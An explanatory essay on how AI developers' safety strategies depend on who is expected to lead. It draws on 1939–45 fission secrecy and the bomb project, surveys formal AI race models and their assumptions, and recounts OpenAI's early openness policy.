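# How safety strategies depend on which actor is expected to reach advanced AI first

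## What an AI developer decides, and why the expected leader matters

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each developer needs a plan, called its safety strategy, to keep its models from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or a model acting against its makers' intentions. Part of this strategy covers how to train and test the developer's own models, and the rest concerns other developers. A company that expects to build the most powerful AI first can plan as though its own conduct will determine the outcome. A company that expects to come second needs a plan for influencing, overtaking or coexisting with the leader, and that plan will depend heavily on whether it trusts the leader.

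The *frontier* means the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. The *leader* is the developer (or country) with the most capable models, and a *follower* is one that trails it. A *lead* is the time a follower would need to match the leader's present capability, usually given in months. Nobody can observe a lead directly, because outsiders can compare only the models they can access, the leader may have a stronger model it hasn't released, and the follower's future speed is a guess. So developers act on beliefs about the lead that can be badly wrong.

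*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes a great deal of computing, but copying them is only about as hard as copying any other very large file. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards.

### The four decisions

A developer's publication policy determines what it discloses about its methods and results. Suppose developer A is twelve months ahead of developer B, and four of those months come from a training method that B has not found. If A publishes the method, its lead drops to eight months, and it gets little in return, because B knows few things that A doesn't. B has no lead to lose, and if it publishes, other followers get closer to A, which is attractive if B regards A's dominance as the main danger. (OpenAI promised openness at its founding in 2015, when Google looked like the probable leader.)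 But A can read B's papers too, and probably has more computers to run the ideas on, so publishing weakens a dominant rival only if the other followers gain more from the papers than the rival does. Publishing safety research is an easier decision, since most developers would like their competitors to have it, though plenty of it also makes models more useful, so sharing it gives up some of the lead.

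Release policy determines who may use a model, when, and with what safeguards. A release brings in money and users, but it also exposes the model to misuse, shows trailing developers what is possible, and lets them train a copy on the model's outputs, a technique called distillation. A developer with no rival close behind can test for longer or limit access to selected users. If a rival is about to release something equivalent, holding back prevents less harm because the ability will soon be available anyway. This argument is somewhat suspect, because every developer in a close race can make it at the same time, and then all of them release earlier than any of them wanted to. Releasing *open weights*, which anyone can download, is the most extreme form of release because nobody can take them back.

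Security is how tightly a developer guards its weights and unpublished methods. For a leader, guarding weights helps protect its lead. If the weights are stolen, a twelve-month lead can shrink to almost nothing overnight for the current model, though the thief still has to learn how to build the next one. A follower has no lead to protect, and its weights are worth little to the leader. But they may be worth a lot to a criminal group that could not have trained a similar model, so a follower still has reasons to guard them that are unrelated to the race.

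A developer also decides how fast to move. A leader twelve months ahead that spends three months on extra safety tests is still nine months ahead, but one with a two-month lead falls a month behind. That loss is mostly commercial if the rival is careful, but if the rival is reckless, the pause has left the most powerful system with a less careful developer. Formal race models try to quantify this trade-off.

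| Decision | Belief: we lead | Belief: a careful rival leads | Belief: a careless or hostile rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Withhold methods, because each disclosure shortens the lead. Share safety results that give little else away. | Share safety results freely, because the leader will use them well. Methods could still help a reckless third party. | Unclear. Openness helps other followers catch up, but the leader learns from it as well. |
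| Release | Test for longer or restrict access, because no rival product forces the date. | Little reason to hurry, because a rushed release adds risk and puts pressure on the leader. | Strong temptation to release early or open the weights, to take users and influence from the leader. |
| Security | As tight as possible, because theft would hand over the whole lead. | Guard against third parties, and want the leader to do the same, because its weights are the bigger prize. | Little to protect from the leader except methods it lacks. Other thieves remain a worry. |
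| Pace | Slow down for safety work while the lead lasts. | Hold back or help, because a close chase could push the leader into cutting corners. | Speed up if overtaking looks feasible. Otherwise seek an agreement or regulation, because a hopeless chase only adds pressure. |

A developer can weigh the table's reasons differently or reject them. The columns also depend on a judgement about developers' character, which developers are poorly placed to make because each is likely to consider itself careful. A developer that wrongly believes a hostile rival is ahead will accept dangers to compete in a race that isn't happening.

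### Fission research and the fear of Germany

That last mistake has a precedent. In December 1938 German chemists found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution and was then in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, the result might be a chain reaction that could power a reactor or perhaps a bomb. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that before anyone had tested this, he wanted to keep the result from Germany. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. The letter, which survives in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard, warns of bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments".

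Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought the danger was remote and put it at about ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote when the outcome is death. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

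By mid-March the Columbia physicists had detected the neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, but asked it to delay printing them. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what followed from private papers and interviews. Joliot's team published its detection of neutrons in *Nature*, and Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can run, was still unpublished. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, the French would have to do the same, because Columbia could read Joliot's results but Joliot couldn't read Columbia's.

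On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but that printing wait until they were sure no harm would follow. Manuscripts would meanwhile circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan.

Joliot refused. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to one letter that had already appeared in print. Weart found further reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only known sponsors were two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If they kept quiet and others published, they would lose the credit, and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear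 power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also thought the manuscripts would leak to Germany anyway. In a later letter to Szilard, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but said it had to cover every laboratory able to work on the question.

Szilard was worried about Germany, but the competitor Joliot could see was Columbia, and Fermi had written to him in February about the American experiments without mentioning secrecy. Given what Joliot could see from Paris, publishing was a reasonable decision, but it had the effect Szilard feared. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and that note prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Weart holds that it set off official research programmes in both countries.

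American physicists began censoring themselves a year later. In spring 1940 Fermi measured how strongly neutrons are absorbed by carbon, a candidate material for slowing them in a reactor. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret and Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the department sided with Szilard. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on the subject, with no government involvement. Two papers on the discovery of plutonium reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941, according to APS News (2024), but came out only after the war.

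The carbon measurement is the best evidence that the secrecy held Germany back. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, got it wrong, and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, the rare heavy form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart says only that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and that caution is fair. The secret mattered as much as it did because of a German error that nobody in New York could have counted on.

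### What happened when the belief failed

The United States built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, which General Leslie Groves directed from September 1942. Fear of Germany made the work urgent. Many of those involved thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). Yet by the end of 1942, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme. For about two years, the Americans were competing with a German effort that had mostly stopped.

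The Allies learned in Strasbourg that Germany was behind in developing an atomic bomb. Alsos, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear work, entered the city on 25 November 1944 and seized the papers of several German physicists. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, describes what Samuel Goudsmit, the unit's chief scientist, read in them. The Germans had not separated a useful quantity of uranium-235, the form of uranium a bomb needs, and as late as August 1944 they had only recently begun reactor experiments. Goudsmit put them about where the Americans had been in 1940. Historians still argue over German intentions and competence, but that dispute concerns why Germany was behind and doesn't change the fact that it was. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, insists that this was a real weapons programme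 run by competent people.

One decision did follow the evidence. General Bedell Smith, chief of staff to the Allied commander Dwight Eisenhower, asked the government's science chief, Vannevar Bush, whether the armies should attack faster and accept heavier casualties to end the war before Germany had a bomb. According to Houghton, Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them.

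The bomb project carried on at full speed. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, writes that the finding about Germany "made no difference" to it. But it mattered to Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, who had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was shocked but stayed because, as he explains in a passage Underwood (2009) quotes in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out Germany finding a shortcut to the bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to quit the project for moral reasons.

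In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir of leaving the atomic bomb project, Rotblat lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying when only he left. The most common was curiosity: they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he says, were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his example had little chance of influencing others.

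Officials had their own reasons to continue. By 1944 the project had used enormous resources, and members of Congress were asking why. James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Germany had also never been the whole official case. Makhijani quotes a March 1942 memo in which Bush gave Roosevelt two arguments, that the bomb might decide the war and that an enemy might get it first. The findings at Strasbourg removed only the second. By May 1943 a senior committee already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because German scientists could have learned more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani admits that the evidence on targeting is fragmentary, but it suggests that the scientists and their superiors had different plans.

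The United States also had a new rival in the Soviet Union. By early 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum, Alsos was working to keep German scientists and materials out of Soviet hands. In March, at Groves's request, American bombers destroyed a uranium plant north of Berlin that lay in the planned Soviet zone.

A policy adopted because of a belief can therefore continue after the belief proves false. Fear of a German bomb was enough to start the project, but only people with authority over it could stop it, and by 1944 they had other reasons to continue. Szilard, who had done more than almost anyone to start the project, kept to the original reason for it, and in 1945 he petitioned against using the bomb on Japan. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, argues that this looks like a change of heart only because the project's goals had changed.

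The secrecy scheme was better designed in this respect than the bomb project, which seems to have had no provision for ending. The cable to Joliot specified how long the delay should last, and Breit told editors that he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates.

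## Race models: how a lead, enmity and information affect safety

Race models are small mathematical games in which several developers compete to finish a technology first, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. Economists and political scientists use them to study decisions like the one faced by the people who built the atomic bomb, who had to decide how much risk to accept without knowing how far along their rival was. The numbers in these games don't correspond to anything measurable, but the games are useful for working out whether a larger lead or a more hostile rival makes a developer more or less cautious, and which assumptions that answer depends on.

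### The 2013 model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released as a report in 2013 and the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and only its AI matters. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

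A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, or how much it loses when a rival wins safely. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (Some people would presumably prefer the disaster, but the model leaves them out.)

Chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Safety precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so when µ is 10 the most capable team nearly always wins, but when µ is 0.1 a mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

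What they choose depends on what they know. Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three cases, with n teams:

- *No information.* Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- *Private information.* Each team knows only its own capability. It chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams are more careful.
- *Public information.* Everyone knows every capability. The leader chooses s = D/e, where D is its lead over the second team.

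Safety is capped at 1 in each case. The table shows the chance of disaster for sample values, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, except when information is private and skill matters a lot. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

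The race is always safest when teams know no one's strength, including their own, because a team then has little reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and so does a strong team that can see a rival close behind. When µ is large, public information is the most dangerous case, because two closely matched teams at the top are enough to produce a reckless winner. With private information, a reckless winner requires every team to be weak, which is less likely. Private information can become the more dangerous of the two when both µ and enmity are low, as in the table's last row.

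Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers can now run each other's released models and compare them with their own. According to the race model, this makes their position more dangerous than that of groups in 2013.

### Why the leader's safety is D/e

The public-information result matters most for a developer that believes it is ahead. The paper explains the result only briefly, but its derivation takes just a few lines.

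Suppose the leader's capability is c and its rival's is c − D. If the leader chooses safety s, its score is c − s, and the rival can beat that only with a safety level below s − D. The rival would go just under that line, since cutting further adds risk for nothing, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the rival. The rival is indifferent when

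(1 − e)s = s − D, which gives s = D/e.

If the leader is any more careful than this, the rival overtakes it, and if the leader is any less careful, it takes more risk than it needs to stay ahead. This result matches the formula in the paper. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also reach it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, as a limiting case of a more general model, and add that the rival's safety level is (1 − e)D/e.

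At enmity 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a safety level of 0.2, a lead of 0.3 gives it 0.6, and it needs a lead of 0.5 to be fully safe. Leads are measured in capability, not months, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 could choose a safety level 0.3 higher than its rival's and still tie. In the first example, where the leader's safety level is 0.2, the rival does about equally well by winning or standing aside. Winning requires a safety level just under 0.1, which is worth about 0.1, and standing aside is worth 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 0.1.

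This calculation uses only the rival's enmity. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but if the teams differed, the leader's own feelings about losing would not affect how careful it could be. That would depend on how badly the team behind wanted to stop it, which the leader has to guess.

### A leader that is wrong about its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams with public information judge the gap correctly. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, extends their rule to a leader that misjudges its lead. It assumes that the leader sets its safety level by the lead it believes it has and cannot change that level later, that the rival knows the true gap and sees the leader's choice before making its own, and that enmity is 0.5.

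| True lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Rival | Just under 0.5 | Just over 50% |

A leader that mistakes a lead of 0.3 for one of 0.1 cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.2. This doubles the chance of disaster and benefits no one, because the leader would also have won with safety at 0.6.

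A leader that mistakes a lead of 0.1 for one of 0.3 loses the race. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, which the rival can overtake with any safety level below 0.5. The rival does so because overtaking is worth nearly 0.5 to it, while standing aside is worth 0.3. But the resulting AI is safer than the one a well-informed leader would have built, since that leader would have lowered its safety level to 0.2.

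The outcomes differ so much because only the winner's safety level matters. A leader that underrates its lead chooses a low safety level out of fear and wins, exposing everyone to the resulting risk. If it overrates its lead, it chooses a high safety level and loses to a rival that needed to go only slightly lower.

This isn't a good argument for overconfidence. If the leader notices the rival overtaking and can still cut its own safety, the two will undercut each other until the leader is back at a safety level of 0.2. Slight overconfidence is also worse than none. A leader that mistakes a lead of 0.1 for 0.12 chooses a safety level of 0.24, and the rival wins with just under 0.14, which is less safe than 0.2. At enmity 1, a leader that mistakes a lead of 0.1 for 0.3 lowers the chance of disaster from 90% to about 80%, but its expected payoff falls from 0.1 to zero. A developer that hates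 its rival could reasonably prefer the correct estimate, despite the higher risk of disaster.

Still, the most damaging error here is overestimating how close a rival is. The Allied fear of a German bomb was an extreme case.

### Luck, secrecy and the missile race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, two states compete, and a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its advantage in performance, which is again capability minus safety. A parameter called *decisiveness* sets how steeply it rises. A performance advantage of 0.1 gives a state about a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, and more than 99% when it is 50. As decisiveness approaches infinity, the model becomes the 2013 one.

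More decisive races, in which the outcome depends less on luck, are usually more dangerous because competitors gain more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are close cut safety sharply. In a simulation with enmity 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6, and is safer below that. The finding that information raises risk therefore applies to races in which small advantages settle the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such races late in a technology's development, when researchers know what works.

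Their historical example of a false belief is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force already believed privately that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States built faster, and by 1961, when it learned its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

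Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to illustrate private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. They contrast it with the space race, where the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed everyone that the United States and the Soviet Union were close. The contrast isn't very convincing, because both cases involve the same two countries in the same month, and one could easily have sorted them differently. The missile race also fits the private-information case only loosely, since the Americans had a definite but wrong estimate of their rival rather than no idea. It does, however, show a country that was ahead speeding up while believing it was behind.

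The model implies that a state far ahead should prove its lead, because a rival that can see it has no hope of winning has no reason to cut corners on safety. States that are nearly level are better off not knowing how close they are, at least when small advantages are decisive.

### Is a wide gap safer?

In the 2013 model, a wider lead is always at least as safe as a narrow one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that whether a wider lead is safer depends on the laggard. In their game, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, either state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the riskiest. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then use it safely, unless the other has already won or caused a disaster.

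A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level can be somewhat patient. The danger comes from a state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning with the technology it has. In one example, using the best technology a state can build carries an 11% chance of disaster per attempt, compared with 1% for technology one step less advanced. A laggard that gambles on its best technology takes the 11% risk. If it caught up, it could use equally powerful technology at a 1% risk because it would understand that technology better. A tie is therefore safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well. When enmity is low or the technology works poorly, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

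Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.3, both states can hold off from using the riskiest version if its chance of disaster is above about 20%. If that chance falls below about 17%, both use it at every stage, and the total risk jumps. Sharing safety research may therefore not always be worthwhile, although large improvements still help, as does any improvement once states are already using the riskiest version. Where several equilibria exist, the paper reports the safest, so a real race could go worse.

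*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the worry that laggards take more risks. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move brought 1.5 steps of progress against 1 for a safe move and earned more in every round, but it added to the player's private risk of a setback at the end, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game. Players who fell behind chose unsafe moves more often, and those who were ahead chose them less often. Players also tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move. The analysis was exploratory, and people playing a short game are a weak guide to how a company's board would act, but the pattern matches the models in which the follower takes the larger risks.

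A wide lead also makes the leader more careful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), but it doesn't necessarily make the race safe, because the follower may still race. The paper models two states that either race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are nearly level, both race if they give too little weight to the harm of a catastrophe, and both pause if they give it a great deal. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because the pause is its best chance to overtake. The paper calls this outcome "Subversion".

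These disagreements depend mostly on whether a follower can cause a disaster while it is still behind. In the 2013 model it can't, because only the winner's AI matters and a distant follower can't win. Stafford and colleagues let a follower deploy immature technology at any time, so being behind makes it more dangerous. In an extension of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions also affect safety, and the more they matter, the higher the risk. For AI, the answer probably depends on the kind of harm. An AI system can help someone make a weapon without being the best in the world, but a disaster that requires the most capable system can only come from whoever has it.

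A lead can also give a country time to respond if its rival breaks an agreement, because the rival first has to close the gap. The one-shot models leave this out, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of verified restraint between countries, includes it. In its model, a rival that depends little on borrowed methods closes the gap sooner. The model doesn't connect the lead to the odds of winning if the race resumes, so it can't show whether a wider lead would also tempt the leader to break the agreement.

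A leader can also persuade a laggard to give up a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses this kind of deal and finds that, when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the leader is moderately ahead, not if the leader is dominant or the race is close.

### Races in which firms can watch and respond

In the 2013 model, teams compete for one prize and each chooses once, whereas AI companies earn money throughout the race and can change course when they see what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed rate, slower than that maximum. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen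 only while the more capable model is ahead of safety knowledge. Before any disaster, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In this model, the leader slows or stops while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. Both then advance capabilities only as fast as safety work progresses. If the danger is low, pacing doesn't last, because either firm does better by racing. If the danger is high, pacing can last, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

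In one of their examples, a leader with a small advantage considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival will keep racing after that, slowing down is worth slightly less than racing at once (0.3396 versus 0.3448 per unit of the leader's current profit), so the leader races. With the same lead, it slows down if it expects the rival to join it in pacing. The leader is also less likely to slow down if safety has fallen too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

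Openness helps in this game. Suppose firms keep each new model private for six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed. A firm that secretly raced through those six months would gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before anyone found out. A longer delay makes secret racing more tempting, and in the middle range of danger, pacing can fail altogether once the delay passes a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an evaluator working inside the company.

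This seems to contradict the 2013 result, but in the 2013 model teams can't make promises or respond to broken ones, so a team that sees a close rival can only cut its safety. When firms move repeatedly, seeing what a rival is doing also lets them reward restraint and respond to cheating.

Openness can still reduce safety in some repeated games. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay can eliminate these equilibria, but it also lets each firm wait for the other to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small increase in transparency can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and a larger increase restores it. When trust is very low, meaning that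 each firm thinks the other is quite likely the type that never stops, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.

### When regulation helps

Outside rules can help if racing makes everyone worse off, but even in theory it doesn't always do so. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that play safe or unsafe and gradually imitate whoever does better. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. The most interesting results concern short races for a very large prize, where profits made during the race hardly matter.

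If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives s times sooner, but each developer keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the group when s(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets at most half, so safety spreads through the population only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

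When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being told to. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if all were safe, but they drift towards unsafe work, and regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation reduces their total gains. In long races, where steady profits matter more than the final prize, safe strategies do much better, though Han and colleagues would encourage more risk under some conditions.

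In the model by Han and colleagues, speed is the better choice when the risk of disaster is low, and a 30% risk would count as low. This conclusion deserves suspicion because they measure welfare as the average gain of the developers in the race. They report that their results hold when participants share the harm, but the measure still leaves out harm to people outside the race, who in the case of AI are nearly everyone.

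Regulators can also change how many firms compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises, which agrees with the usual result in the 2013 model. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off on average if anyone reaches AGI. Mergers can therefore make the public safer in some circumstances, though leading firms would have a self-interested reason to cite this result.

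### The assumptions doing most of the work

A single winner makes a race more intense, but firms can race without one. In the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can race to disaster even though there is no final prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, disregard for the risk a firm imposes on others, and the contest for a prize. Sharing the winnings would therefore remove only part of the pressure.

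The trade-off between safety and speed matters more. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only k units, the same steps as before would give the leader a safety level of D/(ke). With a lead (D) of 0.1 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 when k is 1, 0.4 when k is a half, and 1 when k is a fifth. Halving k does as much for the leader's safety as doubling the lead, and a developer can work on reducing k without knowing who is ahead. Safety work often makes a model more useful, and the work that does so doesn't slow the developer down, so a small lead or a hostile rival is no excuse for skipping it.

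Most of these models also treat developers as equally responsible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes furthest, with two identical players whose safety knowledge grows at the same fixed rate. In other models, a leader and a follower differ in capability, but they usually dislike disaster equally, and a given amount of precaution protects both equally well. Developers who say they must win because their rival is careless are relying on a difference that these models mostly leave out. Emery-Xu and colleagues include it by letting some states mind a disaster less than others. The careless state chooses less safety, and racing against it leads the careful state to choose less safety than it would against an equally careful rival.

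## OpenAI's move from openness to withheld models, 2014 to 2021

OpenAI's founders thought Google was ahead of them, and they didn't trust it. Most race models leave out this kind of rival. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that openly aimed to build general AI, adding one of the world's best research groups to its enormous stock of computers, data and money. For the next several years Google was the obvious favourite to build human-level AI first, if anyone did.

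Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, met DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012. According to Readly's *The control key* (2023), Musk told Hassabis that he was building rockets partly so that human consciousness could survive a catastrophe on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson writes that Musk later tried to raise money to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind.

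### The founding emails

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The Verge (2024) reported the email when it came out in a lawsuit, and the full exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and emails that OpenAI published itself.

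Altman's reasoning resembles Szilard's in 1939. Both thought that a dangerous technology was coming whatever they did, and that the wrong people might get it first. But Szilard wanted secrecy and Altman proposed sharing, which makes sense given where each thought his rival stood. Szilard had results that Germany might not have found yet, whereas OpenAI had none, and Google already knew most of what a new laboratory could publish.

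Altman never proposed releasing everything. In June he wrote of an ongoing conversation about what to open-source and what to withhold, and in November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), the public announcement of 11 December, put more emphasis on openness. It said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents with the world, and wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day, that phrase ends "as is possible safely". It seems that "safely" was removed within days, because the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter version six days later.

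Openness also helped with hiring, where OpenAI was at a disadvantage. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted the laboratory to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, because he thought this was the best way to become a leading institution. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to the whole team, and Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". OpenAI had no lead to protect, so openness would have been attractive even if its founders had never thought about safety.

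### Openness as a counterweight

Altman and Musk explained the safety case to the journalist Steven Levy when OpenAI launched. Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes the interview at length. Altman expected OpenAI's AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said that everyone, not just Google, would be able to use it. Levy asked whether that would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

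This works only if AIs with different owners stay close enough in strength to restrain one another and their owners can control them, and Alexander doubted that either condition would hold.

He replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral works faster, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. If Dr. Good publishes what he knows while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so under full openness the most careless developer with enough computers would finish first.

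How much this matters depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves slowly, many similar systems will exist at once and people will have time to correct them. Alexander accepted that ownership would then be the main worry and that OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. But he feared a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from roughly the level of an animal to far beyond humans within weeks or months. He argued that it took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach nuclear weapons. Computers also aren't limited in size by the birth canal, as human brains are. In a hard takeoff, a balance among many AIs would have no time to form, and test results from the weaker system might not hold for the stronger one.

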